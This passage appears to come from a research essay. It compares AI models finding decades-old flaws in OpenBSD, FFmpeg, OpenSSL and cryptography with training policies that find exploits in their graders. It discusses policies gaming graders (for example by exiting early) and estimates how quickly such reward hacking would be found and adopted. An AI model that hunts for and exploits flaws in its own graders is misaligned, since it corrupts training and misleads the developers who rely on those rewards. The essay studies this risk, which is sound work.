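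One of the flaws it found was in OpenBSD code from 1998 and allowed an attacker to crash a computer remotely. The flaw had been there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

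Other AI tools have also found old flaws in widely used software. The table combines Carlini and colleagues' results with examples from TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* and ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*:

| Software | When the finding became public | Age of the flaws | Reported search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | January 2026 | Some of the 12 dated from 1998 | Not reported |
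| OpenBSD | April 2026 | 27 years | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, a video library | April 2026 | 16 years | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| Linux | By November 2026 | 59 bugs, over 8 years old on average | One researcher and one intern for three months |
| NGINX, a web server | November 2026 | Present since 2015 | Not reported |

The costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg cover whole searches that found several flaws each.

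The FFmpeg flaw shows that a program can pass an enormous number of random tests and still contain a mistake that someone reading the code can find. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and written whole papers about how to do it. But the flaw affects only video frames with a structure that normal video never comes close to, so random changes to ordinary files are very unlikely to trigger it. Someone who understands the code can work out what such a frame would look like. The flaw wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

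Sometimes the old tests couldn't have found the flaw however long they ran, because a fuzzer tests only the code that its test program reaches. SC Media's *Google's AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities* reports that Google used a language model to write new test programs in 2023 and 2024. These reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code and found 26 flaws. One had been in OpenSSL for about 20 years, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. Google said that the old test programs could not have found any of the 26.

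People may also have stayed away from old code because they thought others had already checked it. Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code as a doctoral student, says in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* that most hackers would have assumed this about his code. A flaw's age doesn't show how much effort anyone has put into finding it. Developers who reuse an environment because earlier models never exploited it could be making the same mistake.

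Carlini and colleagues also compared models with the same number of attempts. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a collection that Google had been fuzzing for years. They rated the worst crash in each run on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at the third level. Claude Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

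Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find software flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Developers train models on programming tasks to improve these same abilities, so a model may get better at finding flaws in its graders even if nobody intends it to.

A better searcher can also find a way to exploit a flaw that people already know about. The PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language used across much of the web, had known about one flaw since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that researchers began an audit with OpenAI's tools on July 30, 2026 and identified an exploitable vulnerability on August 11. Developers who notice a flaw in a grader and judge it harmless could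 likewise turn out to be wrong when they train their next model.

Many flaws may remain even after these discoveries. AISLE, the company whose tools found the OpenSSL flaws, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each improvement in AI makes some previously undiscoverable flaws discoverable and exposes harder ones behind them. AISLE has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits Böhme and Falk's finding that a few common bugs accompany a large number of rare ones.

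### When a stated assumption fails

Cryptography assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, and that assumption can also fail when a better searcher appears. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in deployed cryptography that, like the OpenBSD flaw, had been there from the start. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

Still, the scope of the discovery was much clearer than it would be for a flaw in a training environment. The companies could say that the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. If developers discover that a policy can exploit one grader by exiting early, they usually have no list of the other environments where the same exploit would work but no policy has tried it.

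Cryptographers also have established ways to check whether an attack works. In July, Anthropic published an attack on the HAWK signature scheme and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is harder to check because it is only a speed-up. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

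People can also replace cryptography that stops being secure. The two companies brought the move to post-quantum standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green writes that the timing could hardly be better, because the world is already switching to new schemes. He thinks AI will, at best, give people real confidence in the hard problems that survive, but it could also undermine all of them.

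Until the switch is complete, obscurity partly protects the affected systems. The companies have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They also warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Secrecy is useful because it gives people time to move to a replacement. A developer who discovers an exploit could likewise keep the details private while repairing the affected environments.

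### Limits of the comparison with software

Obscurity protected some of this software for a long time. When ITPro reported the NGINX flaw, it had existed since 2015, but nobody had seen attackers use it. According to Hindustan Times, most cyberattacks don't involve previously unknown flaws. Even a year of obscurity would be enough for a training run that lasts a few weeks.

Like the collections of simulator bugs, these reports cover only flaws that someone found, so they can't show what share of old flaws can now be found. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic could describe only a few of them.

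AI models had several advantages in these searches that a policy in training may not have. In the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches, Mythos Preview had the source code, as many attackers do, and could study it without doing another task at the same time. The researchers had asked it to look for flaws, and a separate tool could reliably confirm many of the crashes it caused. A policy sees only what its environment shows it, and the grader's code may be on another machine. Hiding the code doesn't fully protect the grader, though, because Mythos Preview also found ways to attack programs without their source code.

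Training environments, however, have usually had much less scrutiny than OpenBSD or OpenSSL. Their developers may have written them recently and quickly, and few outsiders see them. Their remaining flaws are therefore probably easier to find, on average, than flaws that have survived decades of expert review.

A policy also gets far more attempts than Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview on OpenBSD. Suppose a policy looks for flaws in its grader in one of every 1,000 answers, and each search has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an exploit, roughly the success rate for the OpenBSD flaw. With 10,000 answers per training step, the policy would find the exploit about once every 100 steps. An attacker may need only one success, but the policies in the junk-answer experiment received at least 234 rewards before they adopted an exploit. Collecting that many would take more than 23,000 steps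 if the rate never rose. A stronger policy that looked for flaws in one of every ten answers would find the exploit about once per step and could collect 234 rewards in about 234 steps, even if each search was no more likely to succeed.
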